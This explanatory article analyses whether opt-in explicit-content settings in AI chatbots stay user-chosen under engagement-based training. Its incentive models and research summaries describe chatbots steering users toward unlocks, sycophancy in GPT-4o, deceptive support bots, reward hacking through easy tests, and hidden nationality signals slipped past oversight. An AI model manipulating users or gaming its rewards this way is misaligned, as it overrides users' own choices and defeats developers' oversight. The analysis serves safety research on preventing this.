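# Whether opt-in content settings stay opt-in under engagement pressure in AI products

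## What an opt-in content setting is and when an unlock is the user's own choice

An opt-in content setting is a control in an AI product that changes the kinds of material the product will produce and stays off until the user switches it on. The material is usually erotica, graphic violence or harsh language. A chatbot with such a setting restricts this material by default, and an adult who wants explicit or gory fiction has to unlock it by switching the setting on.

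People disagree about what a chatbot should write, and an opt-in setting lets each adult decide privately, provided that turning it on is the user's own choice. The company behind a chatbot often earns more when people use it for longer, and developers may train the chatbot on signs that users are pleased. If looser content leads people to use the chatbot for longer or enjoy it more, both the business and the training process favour more unlocks, whatever a particular user wants. Nobody appears to have measured directly how often chatbots talk people into such settings, so the evidence has to come from related subjects, such as experiments on defaults, older content filters and studies of companion chatbots.

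### Who may loosen a limit

A content setting operates within several layers of permission. The company that trains the model decides what it should never produce. A developer who builds an app on the model chooses what to allow within those limits, and the user chooses from the options the developer leaves open. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, both publish documents describing this arrangement.

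OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The current edition dates from 29 October 2026, when the company regrouped its guidance around five values, as it announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command, the ranking that decides whose instruction wins, fundamentally unchanged. The edition of October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has five levels:

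- **Root.** Rules that nobody can override, not even OpenAI through a message to the model. The ban on sexual content involving minors is one.
- **System.** Rules that OpenAI can vary, for instance by product or by the user's age, but that developers and users cannot touch.
- **Developer.** Instructions from whoever builds the app.
- **User.** Instructions from the person in the conversation, together with defaults that only an explicit instruction can change.
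- **Guideline.** Weak defaults that context alone can shift.

That edition assigned different levels to the kinds of material people tend to group together as "adult". Swearing was at guideline level, so a user could allow it implicitly, for example by asking for a realistic pirate. Gratuitous abuse was one level up, so the model would insult a user who explicitly asked for a roast, but should not start doing so just because the tone of the conversation seemed to invite it. Erotica and extreme gore were at system level, with exceptions for scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts. A user who asked for a sex scene on a train was to get a steamy but non-graphic version, whatever else they instructed.

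OpenAI therefore has to allow erotica before users can opt in to it. The company wrote in the same edition that it was exploring ways to let developers and users generate erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts, and it later planned an adult mode for ChatGPT. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has explicit modes.

Whether an unlock is the user's own choice depends a good deal on whether permission was explicit or implicit. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explained that it requires explicit instructions to change user-level defaults because they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Thepassage concerned truthfulness and objectivity, but the reasoning applies at least as well to content limits. OpenAI has also committed that personalisation in its own consumer products should never override anything above guideline level, one of the red lines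 that Mowshowitz found unchanged in 2026. A chatbot that has learned a user's tastes may therefore swear more freely with that user, but it should not become abusive on the same grounds.

Anthropic's scheme is broadly similar but uses different names. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls developers "operators". Within Anthropic's policies, operators can change Claude's defaults, for example by asking for depictions of violence in a fiction-writing app. They can also narrow the defaults, let users change Claude's behaviour up to the operator's own permissions, or stop users from changing it. If an app built on Claude gave users a switch for violent fiction, the operator would be passing on part of its own permission.

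Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. Even where an operator has allowed violent fiction, Claude may hold back if the user appears to be a minor. A sentence of context from the user can also unlock content, much as a switch does in other companies' products. For example, a user might write that they are a nurse and need frank information about overdoses, and Claude cannot verify the claim. Anthropic calls the question of how much latitude to give such claims "frankly, a difficult one". Unlocking content this way leaves much less of a record that the user made a choice than changing a setting does.

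### Opting in to permission and opting in to caution

An opt-in content setting is off until the user turns it on. Turning it on can make the product more permissive, by allowing material that the default holds back, or more cautious, by applying a filter that the default leaves off.

ChatGPT's "Reduce sensitive content" switch is an opt-in to more caution, at least for adults. With it on, ChatGPT may respond more carefully to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, content promoting unhealthy dieting, and some other topics. According to OpenAI's help page *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, the switch is on by default for teen accounts, and the teenager cannot turn it off while teen protections apply. A parent with a linked account may be able to. If ChatGPT predicts that an eligible account belongs to someone under 18, the teen experience starts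 automatically, even if the user entered an adult's date of birth. An adult wrongly placed in the teen experience can verify their age to leave it.

When OpenAI identifies the holder of a teen account as 18 or older, the content filter turns off automatically, and the user can turn it back on under Settings > Safety. OpenAI does not automatically reset the account's other settings at that point.

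There is a reasonable case for this. The filter came on because of the user's age and not at the user's request, so the reason for it is gone once the age changes. Still, an eighteen-year-old who liked the filter has to notice that it is gone and look for it. Someone who verifies their age for another reason, such as to reach a different adult feature, also gets a looser filter. By the definition above this is not an unlock, because the user has switched nothing on, but the range of content can widen this way without anybody choosing that in particular.

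OpenAI describes "Reduce sensitive content" as an added safeguard, not a separate mode, so turning it off leaves ordinary ChatGPT with its ordinary limits. An adult account is still subject to OpenAI's general limits on explicit material, including system-level limits that no user can override. It is also subject to OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), under which people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. An adult who has the setting off has declined extra caution but has not opted in to erotica.

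The direction of a setting also determines what a company under commercial pressure would have to do. Suppose looser content increases use, which may be false for many products. If users must opt in to looser content, the company gains only when they act, so it has a motive to prompt them. It doesn't need to prompt anyone when looser content is the default and the filter is opt-in, because it gains if users do nothing. It can simply leave the filter two menus deep, which gives outsiders no pop-up or persuasive message to point to.

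### Ratings, rewards and return visits

Engagement pressure can affect a setting through the product's designers and through the model's training.

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then train it further to give the sort of reply people want, and much of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model produces a reply, the reply receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring replies more likely. This repeats a very large number of times. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which reply a person would prefer. Its predictions supply the reward for far more replies than people could read. Ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up, can also supply rewards.

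The training procedure reinforces whatever raised the score, including behaviour nobody intended. If raters tend to like flattery, flattery becomes more common, though no developer asked for it. OpenAI acknowledges that one reason its models fall short of its Model Spec is that training can inadvertently teach behaviour inconsistent with it.

Ratings are rarely the whole reward, and companies combine training signals differently. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has its model critique and revise its own responses against written principles during training, rather than relying solely on human feedback. A thumbs-down button is also weak evidence about how a model is trained. OpenAI asks people to use the button to report replies unsuitable for teenagers and writes that this feedback helps improve the protections, which could mean that it serves as a reward signal or that staff read the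 reports.

Engagement signals are measures of use, such as session length, messages sent and return visits. Companies track them because every user generates them, whereas only some users rate replies. They also help predict whether subscribers will renew, and in products that carry advertising, more time spent means more ad space to sell. They are a reasonable first estimate of usefulness, since people tend to come back to a tool that helps them, but they also rise when people come back out of compulsion.

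Both companies have written that they do not want that second kind of use. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they add something to their lives. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which leaves OpenAI to judge which time is beneficial. Both companies present these only as aims. OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic concedes on its web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match its ideals.

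OpenAI adds that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product, which also includes settings, memory and monitoring. A model could fully follow the Spec inside an app whose designers had built every screen to get users to unlock content.

### Would this user have unlocked anyway?

An unlock is user-driven if it would have happened without any push from the interface or the model. This definition is counterfactual because it compares what the user did with what the same user would have done without the push, all else being equal.

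An unlock is user-driven if the user would have unlocked during the same period with or without the push. It is the product of the push if the user would have unlocked only with it. Nobody can observe the same person under both conditions at once, but a company can compare randomly assigned groups. Suppose it shows a prompt to a random half of its adult users, and 30% of them unlock, compared with 20% of the rest. Then the prompt caused at least a third of the unlocks in the prompted group. The true share could be higher, because the prompt may also have put off some people who would otherwise have unlocked. The company cannot tell from this experiment which individual users unlocked because of the prompt.

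Whether a prompt counts as a push also depends on the period measured. A prompt in March may only bring forward a choice the user would have made in June, so it would count as a push if measurement ended in May but not if it ended in July.

Defining "no push" is harder. Users cannot choose a setting they have never heard of, so it has to appear somewhere, under some name. A workable baseline is a plainly worded entry in the ordinary settings menu, plus a model that answers questions about the setting when users ask. Against that baseline, the answer to the counterfactual question can become no in three ways.

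*The default changes.* An interactive-fiction app might ship with graphic violence off. Later, the developer turns it on for every adult account in an update and mentions the change in a line of the release notes. Mara, who plays detective stories on the train, notices that the murders are described more graphically. She never touched the setting and might not know it exists.

Suppose a companion app ends each evening's chat with a full-screen invitation to "go deeper", with a large bright button for mature content and a small grey "not now". Tom dismisses it four nights in a row and taps the bright button on the fifth. Designers call such an interface a dark pattern when it pushes people into choices they would not otherwise make. Tom did switch the setting on himself, and the company's records will show that an adult opted in.

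*The model steers the user.* Suppose the default is restrictive and the settings menu is clear. Priya is writing a romance with a chatbot and has not asked for anything explicit. At the end of each scene, the chatbot mentions that it could make the next one far more intense if a certain setting were on. After a week, she looks for the setting. The fault is in the conversation, so someone who audited only the default and the screens would miss it.

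There is no sharp line between steering and ordinary helpfulness. If Priya had asked why the scene stopped at the bedroom door, mentioning the setting would have been an honest answer. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec makes a similar distinction for paid options, which the model should avoid steering people toward unless doing so clearly fits their explicit goals and circumstances. In one example, a user on the free plan is curious about upgrading but is short of cash and needs only coding hints and help with emails. The model should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough; telling the user to "definitely upgrade" is a violation. Replacing "paid plan" with "explicit mode" gives a fair description of what a non-steering chatbot would do.

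"Opt-in" is a claim about who made the choice, so the counterfactual test suits it even though people are often glad of a push. Tom, for example, may enjoy the app more than before. Anthropic uses a different standard for reliance on Claude, asking whether the person would endorse it on reflection. The two tests can give different results, since a person can welcome an unlock that a prompt brought about and regret one that nobody suggested. Endorsement is probably the better guide to whether the user was harmed, but it does not settle who made the choice. OpenAI takes a similar position in the current Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes: the model may help users reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". On that view, a chatbot's correct guess that Priya would like explicit scenes would still not be her consent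 to them.

### Restrictive defaults stick too

People tend to stay with a default whether it is restrictive or permissive, so it would be a mistake to assume that the safe course is to keep the restrictive default and distrust every unlock. Some adults who would like a franker chatbot never find the setting. Others find it but give up because of friction, the time and effort a choice takes, which may include proving their age. Some are embarrassed to have the choice on record. A horror writer whose scenes keep fading to black may conclude that the product cannot do any better, and leave.

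If 5% of users unlock a setting, it does not follow that the other 95% prefer the restricted version, because some of them might have turned it on if that had been as easy as leaving it off. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat needless restriction as a drawback. Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'". In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI reported that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode". This is evidence of some demand, but people who write in to ask for a feature are a poor sample of those who would use it. OpenAI also gave developers broad latitude on the theory that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. If that is right, competition corrects excessive caution, but it does not similarly correct a product that unlocks too readily.

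This makes a jump in unlocks after a prompt hard to interpret. The prompt may have worn people down, or it may have told them about a setting they already wanted. Whether they leave the setting on afterwards is weaker evidence of what they want than it looks, because it now stays on unless they change it. An active choice, a screen that every user must answer before continuing, keeps inertia from favouring either option, but the wording of the question and the order of the buttons can still influence the answer.

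## Theory: why a model rewarded for engagement could gain by getting users to unlock

Priya's chatbot kept mentioning a setting she had not asked about. Training could produce that habit without anyone intending it if the model earns more reward after users unlock the setting. The strength of this incentive depends on several quantities.

### When a hint pays

Take a conversation in which the content setting is still off. Every message the chatbot sends earns a reward between 0 and 1, which could be the predicted chance of a thumbs up. The average reward per message is r_L while the setting is locked and r_U once the user has unlocked it, and T messages remain. Left alone, the user unlocks with probability p. To keep the algebra short, suppose that anyone who unlocks does so straight away and leaves the setting on. The expected reward from the remaining messages is then

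T·r_L + p·T·(r_U − r_L).

A hint about the setting raises the probability from p to p + δ. It also annoys people, at a cost of c in reward. The hint therefore changes the expected total by δ·T·(r_U − r_L) − c, and hinting pays when

δ·T·(r_U − r_L) > c.

The gain does not depend on the probability p. Users who would have unlocked anyway add nothing to the gain, so all of it comes from unlocks that fail the counterfactual test.

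Suppose locked messages earn an average reward of 0.60 and unlocked ones 0.70, a hint persuades an extra 3 users in 100 to unlock, and the annoyance it causes reduces total reward by 0.05. With 20 messages left, the hint adds 0.03 × 20 × 0.10 = 0.06, which exceeds the reduction. With 10 left, it adds only 0.03, so the result is a net loss. The break-even point is just under 17 messages, so a chatbot that maximised reward within a single conversation would hint early and stop hinting towards the end.

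But the setting stays on after the conversation ends. If the score also counts later visits, T might be 500 messages over a month, and the same hint adds 1.5 to the score while subtracting 0.05. The gain would match the loss even if the hint persuaded only one user in a thousand.

Unlocking may also change how long people talk. If a conversation has T_L messages remaining when locked and T_U when unlocked, the gain becomes δ·(T_U·r_U − T_L·r_L). Suppose the reward per message is 0.60 in both settings, but unlocking extends the conversation from 10 remaining messages to 13. The hint then adds 0.03 × (7.8 − 6.0) = 0.054 to the expected reward, enough to make it worthwhile, even though users like the unlocked messages no better than the locked ones. This matters most for companion chatbots, where researchers have looked at whether conversations with romantic messages last longer.

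### How a later reward reaches an early hint

These sums count rewards that arrive many messages after the hint. A training method that scored each reply only on the user's immediate reaction would capture only the annoyance. The hint can become more common only if the training method credits it with the later reward.

Training on long-run returns does this by design, because reinforcement learning ordinarily looks for a policy, a rule for choosing replies, that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected sum of later ones. Developers often shrink each later reward by a discount factor γ, which users never see, for every step of delay. In the worked example, discounting replaces T with at most γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that limit is 9, so the hint never yields a net gain, however long the conversation runs. At γ = 0.95 it is 19, and the hint yields a net gain if the conversation is long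 enough.

Simulated recommender systems, which choose posts or videos to show people, have learned to invest in this way. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation by Evans and colleagues that used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. The system's early recommendations polarised users, and its later ones succeeded more consistently by catering to that polarisation.

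A single rating for a whole conversation can also carry the reward back to an earlier hint. If the training software credits the user's final rating to every message, a hint at message 3 gets the same credit as the scene at message 20 that the user enjoyed. Over many conversations, the credit for irrelevant messages averages out, but the hint keeps its credit because conversations with a hint end up unlocked slightly more often. If the rating equals the average reward per message, the hint raises it by 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003, while the annoyance lowers it by 0.05/T, which is 0.0025 over 20 messages and 0.005 over 10. This comparison is the original inequality divided by T.

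A company can also reward engagement when it chooses between versions of a model. In an A/B test, it gives different versions to randomly assigned users and compares, for example, how many return the following week. Suppose training scored each reply separately, so neither version learned to give up immediate reward for later reward, but one happens to mention the setting more often. If unlocking raises a user's chance of returning from 40% to 50%, and the extra mentions lead 3 more users in 100 to unlock, that version's retention is 0.3 percentage points higher. With a million users on each version, that difference is about four times the standard error. The company would probably ship the version with higher retention without knowing why more users returned.

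Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this effect in a small experiment. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point off the next one. When the researchers trained the agent by a simple method on its current reward alone, it almost always learned to defect. They then trained many such agents in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These agents often learned to cooperate, giving up immediate reward for more later, even though each agent's own training still ignored future reward. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more likely.

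Reports about GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT in 2025, suggest that companies do choose versions by how often users return. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* relays New York Times reporting that a version labelled "HH" internally became the favourite in A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. The Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025).

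OpenAI released a sycophantic model update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The post also attributes the sycophancy to changes in the training rewards, and notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. Because the trait was flattery, the episode is evidence for the selection mechanism but not for hints about settings.

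### Incentives to influence the source of reward

The inequality is a special case of a problem that researchers had already worked out for recommender systems. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents such a system as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are the system's decision, relevant facts about the world and the reward, and whose arrows show causal influence. The paper proves that the diagram allows an "instrumental control incentive" over a fact exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that fact to the reward. Posts change a user's opinions, and opinions change clicks, so a recommender rewarded for clicks may have an incentive to change opinions. For the chatbot, the path runs from the hint through the setting to the later ratings.

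The formal definition tests whether the expected reward would change if the fact took the value it would have had under a different decision and everything else stayed the same. For the hint, this test isolates the term δ·T·(r_U − r_L). It excludes the annoyance c, which affects the reward by another path.

A diagram cannot establish that an incentive exists or how strong it is, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that a path is necessary for an instrumental goal but does not prove that there is one. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes the further requirement as ability and motive. For the chatbot, ability means that δ is above zero, and motive means that r_U is above r_L.

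Reward tampering is the more drastic case, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems* gives an example of an agent on a grid that should gather diamonds and leave rocks alone. Certain floor tiles determine whether rocks and diamonds count for plus one or minus one, and the agent can flip these values by standing on the tiles. An agent that maximises the reward it observes sets both to plus one and collects everything.

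Whether talking a user into an unlock counts as tampering depends on what the developer assumed. For Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers when its influence breaks a condition under which the designers expected the reward to match their intentions. If a developer treats ratings as a fair guide to quality on the assumption that users choose their own settings, persistent hints from the model break that condition. The parallel with the floor tiles is loose, though, because the user's tastes may not have changed and the user may rate the unlocked scenes honestly. In that case the rating is accurate, and the only problem is that the choice to unlock was not the user's own.

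### When the users change

Users' tastes can change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose criteria for judging a system depend on what the system has done to them. In its main example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step earns −100 because Bob still hates conspiracy content, and every later step earns +100. Over three or more steps, converting him earns the highest total reward.

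Their general theorem covers a world with two possible sets of preferences and an action that permanently switches them. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, every reward-maximising policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. Likewise, in the chatbot inequality, if δ and r_U − r_L are positive, then for any c the gain exceeds c once T is large enough.

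It is harder to say what a developer should do instead. Suppose Priya would rate explicit scenes badly today but well after a month of hints. Scoring each scene by her taste at the time gives the chatbot credit for changing her taste. Scoring the whole month by her final taste gives it even more credit, because her early irritation no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary training on human ratings close to this second rule, since people rate a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them. Scoring everything by Priya's original taste would hold her to it even if she changed her mind without the chatbot's influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either encourages unwanted influence or is so cautious that it often permits the chatbot only to do nothing.

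The share of users who have unlocked can also rise without any user's preferences changing. Krueger and colleagues separate changes in what users want from changes in who the users are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users have unlocked. In one month, a tenth of them leave, along with a fifth of the other 800, who find the chatbot's tone too suggestive. That leaves 180 unlocked users out of 820, so their share rises from 20% to 22% with no new unlocks. If the company trains the next version on the ratings of those who stayed, that version will suit them a little better and the people who left a little worse.

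### A chatbot that shades the truth

So far the hint has been honest and has only drawn attention to a setting. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) analyses an emotional-support chatbot that can keep people talking by misleading them about themselves.

In their model the chatbot knows whether the user needs support and the user does not. The user starts out thinking that the chance is p, and will keep talking only if it seems to be at least x, where x is higher than p. The chatbot earns 1 if the user stays and 0 otherwise. Its best strategy is to tell everyone who needs support that they do, and to say the same to a fraction of the people who are fine:

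[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − x)/x].

If the chatbot misled a larger fraction of the users who are fine, its message would be too unreliable to act on. A share p/x of all users stay. With p = 0.3 and x = 0.5, the chatbot misleads 43% of the users who are fine, and 60% of all users stay. Half of those who stay have no need to.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception does not lower the user's expected payoff. In their set-up, a user gains 1 − x by staying when in need and x by leaving when fine. The expected payoff in this example is 0.35, the same as if the chatbot gave no message. Giving no message is a weak baseline. Under the same payoffs, a chatbot that always told the truth would give the user 0.50, because users would stay exactly when they needed to.

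The model applies to content settings if "needs support" is replaced with "would enjoy explicit mode". A chatbot rewarded for engagement would then recommend the mode to everyone who would enjoy it and to some people who wouldn't. Scepticism protects users, and at x = 0.75 the misled fraction falls to 14%. But the calculation assumes that users know how often the chatbot misleads people and discount its messages correctly. Users who simply believe a friendly chatbot don't get this protection.

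### Where the argument can break

The chatbot gains by getting users to unlock only if unlocked conversations earn more reward, and for many uses they won't. Someone who wants help with a tax form will give the same rating either way. If r_U is below r_L, the chatbot gains by talking people out of unlocking. A higher average for unlocked conversations is weak evidence that unlocking raises ratings, since people who unlock may just be generous raters who would have given 0.70 with the setting off. Persuading an ordinary user to unlock would then earn no extra reward, and the hint itself would only lower the chatbot's reward.

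A model gains from hinting only if hints lead some users to unlock. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that a system will probably have no incentive to change people if its outputs hardly affect them. An age check between the hint and the unlock lowers δ. If a hint persuades one user in 100 instead of three, the break-even point rises from about 17 messages to 50.

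Training also has to produce the hinting behaviour, which is probably the least certain step. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise performance, "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour with enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if it does pick it up. With limited data or too little training, an incentive can be present but have no effect. If the model never mentions the setting during training, it can't be rewarded for doing so.

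The signal may also be weak. In the 20-message example, the hint raises the average conversation rating by only 0.0005 after subtracting the effect of annoyance. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting that difference at two standard errors takes nearly three million conversations with a hint and as many without. With 200 messages left, the net rise is 0.00275, and about 95,000 of each would be enough. The risk is therefore greatest where conversations are long and numerous. Researchers have used simulated user feedback to test whether language models learn this kind of behaviour in practice.

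### Subtracting the average for each setting

The most direct fix is to stop rewarding unlocked messages more than locked ones. The developer calculates the average reward in each setting and subtracts it from the reward for every message sent in that setting. In the worked example, a typical locked message now scores 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, and a typical unlocked one scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. The hint now adds 0.03 × 20 × 0 = 0 and still loses 0.05, so it lowers the total reward. Better writing still raises the reward, since an unlocked reply that would have scored 0.75 now scores +0.05. Longer conversations bring no extra reward, because an average message scores 0.

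The subtraction has to apply to the reward for each later message before the software adds up the rewards. Reinforcement learning already uses baselines widely, but the usual kind is subtracted from the total credited to an action to reduce noise, and it doesn't change the incentive.

The repair works in the example because everybody rates alike. Write b_L and b_U for the averages the developer subtracts. Hinting then pays when

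δ·T·[(r_U − r_L) − (b_U − b_L)] > c,

where r_L and r_U now belong to the person whom the hint might persuade. If that person's own gain from unlocking equals the gap between the averages, the bracket is zero. People who unlock unprompted may differ from everyone else, however, and then it is not. The table keeps the persuadable user at 0.60 locked and 0.70 unlocked, keeps the locked average at 0.60, and varies the average among those who have already unlocked.

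| Average among unlocked users | Adjusted reward per message from a newly persuaded user | Hint's gain at T = 20 | After annoyance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.000 | −0.050 |
| 0.58 | +0.12 | +0.072 | +0.022 |
| 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.060 | −0.110 |

An average of 0.58 could arise if the people who go looking for the setting are hard to please. A newly persuaded user then seems unusually satisfied by comparison, and the hint earns more reward than the 0.06 it earned with no correction. If the developer keeps recalculating the average, the problem shrinks as ordinary users join the unlocked group. Once they make up half of it, the average is 0.64 and the gain is 0.036, which is too little to outweigh the annoyance.

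The unlocked users are generous raters, with an average of 0.80, and the chatbot gains by keeping others out. It may also gain by getting the generous raters to switch back. A user who would give 0.70 with the setting off scores +0.10 against the locked average, but about zero with it on. The correction would then reward the chatbot for reversing a choice the user had made freely.

A finer correction would subtract the reward each user would have generated with the setting on and with it off. Nobody has observed the reward with the setting on for a user who has never unlocked, and the most reliable way to estimate it is to push a random group of people into unlocking. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) raises a second, more general difficulty, which is that removing the incentive on one variable does little if another variable acts as its proxy. If flirtatious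 conversations earn more reward even with the setting off, the chatbot still has a reason to turn conversations flirtatious, and some of those users will then unlock.

### Short-horizon training

A developer could instead set γ = 0, so that later rewards don't count towards the hint and it earns only −0.05. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train models this way but add a second score for each step, an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be. The model can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, provided the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

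One experiment has the same two-step structure as a hint followed by an unlock. A language model first writes tests for a programming task, then earns reward for writing code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were correct but very easy, followed by poor code that passed them. The short-horizon version earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of good tests. In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. Ordinary training, unlike short-horizon training, taught it to signal the nationality through the tone of the summary.

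The method does not discourage a reply that earns reward immediately. If users enjoy a teasing mention of the setting and give it a thumbs up, c is negative and the hint is rewarded without any later unlock. The overseer's judgement also must not depend on what happened after the reply. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the summaries again contained hidden signals of the applicant's nationality. A chatbot developer would make the same mistake by training the overseer on records of which replies came before long conversations.

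*Discovering Agents* (2022) identifies a similar problem in a proposal to reward recommenders for predicted clicks instead of real ones. If the prediction model learned from users whom the recommendations had already influenced, its predictions can restore the incentive to influence people.

Choosing between versions by retention also undoes the protection, as the prisoner's dilemma agents showed. In three of Krueger and colleagues' five runs of Q-learning with γ = 0, agents kept cooperating even without this selection step. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it is in a state with higher rewards. Likewise, a chatbot that often hints at unlocking will talk to more users who have unlocked, and a learner that ignores the setting could attribute their higher ratings to the hinting.

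A short horizon can even create the incentive to hint. Suppose explicit scenes earn 0.80 per message for ten messages while they are novel, then 0.50, against a steady 0.60 for locked scenes. Over 10 messages the hint brings in 0.03 × 2.0 = 0.06, which makes it worthwhile. Over 20 it brings in only 0.03 × 1.0 = 0.03, which does not, the reverse of the original example. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about clickbait, which raises clicks today but reduces trust later, and conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. This complicates the remedy in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where the company planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should discourage flattery that users tire of, but it also raises T, which strengthens the incentive to hint at any unlock they go on enjoying.

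### Path-specific objectives

A path-specific objective still rewards long-term outcomes but removes the incentive to reach them through one causal path. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) first label part of the world "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They then score each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

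In the paper's toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. It does use the short path if the person falls in by accident.

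That is close to what one would want from a chatbot. When the setting is marked as delicate, the training software scores a hint as if the user had not unlocked it, so the hint earns −0.05 at any horizon. If the user unlocks the setting unprompted, the chatbot writes for the unlocked setting as well as it can. The method also suits a content setting better than political opinions, because the product records exactly when the setting changes.

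The scores are harder to get. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method needs, so the developer has to simulate them or make further assumptions. For a user who unlocked after a hint, the developer must estimate how the next 20 messages would have gone with the setting off, and the estimate must not depend on the hint. The same information was missing for the setting averages.

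Removing the incentive may not remove the effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part, here users' preferences, is also stable enough that ordinary side effects do little harm. A chatbot with no incentive to get Priya to unlock might still write love scenes so absorbing that she looks for the setting herself.

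## Experiments on defaults, prompts and friction

The worked example assumed that a hint persuades three users in a hundred, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Researchers have real figures for related choices from experiments that randomly assigned people to different forms, menus and pop-ups and counted what they chose. Most of these experiments dealt with subjects such as pension plans, organ donation, green electricity and tracking cookies. How well the results apply to explicit or violent material depends largely on why the designs influence people.

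### How far a default moves people

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 58 default studies with 73,675 participants. Each study compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. On an opt-in organ donor form, for example, people tick a box if they want to donate, while on an opt-out form they tick it if they don't. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

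The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group differ. If monthly pension savings have a standard deviation of £100, a d of 0.68 means the opt-out group saves £68 more on average.

For a yes-or-no choice, a common rule converts d into a change in the odds, which are the share of people who choose something divided by the share who don't:

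odds ratio = exp(d × π/√3) = exp(0.68 × 1.81) ≈ 3.4.

If 30% of people choose something when they have to opt in, the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 3.4 gives 1.46, which corresponds to about 60% of people. The same calculation raises a 5% share to about 15%.

These conversions are approximate, because Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated d for yes-or-no choices with a different formula, the arcsine transformation. Under that formula, the same d raises 30% to about 63%, close to the first conversion, but raises 5% to about 29%, almost double the first conversion. If few users unlock an explicit mode, the average default effect therefore only loosely predicts how many would have it on if the default changed. In the 38 yes-or-no comparisons, the raw gap between the two versions averaged 27 percentage points.

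The results also varied widely. Of the 58 effects, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning fewer people ended up with the option when it was the default. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

### Effort, endorsement and ownership

Jachimowicz and colleagues examined three proposed reasons people keep defaults. Keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice, which researchers call endorsement. The third explanation, endowment, is that people treat the preselected option as something they already own, so giving it up feels like a loss.

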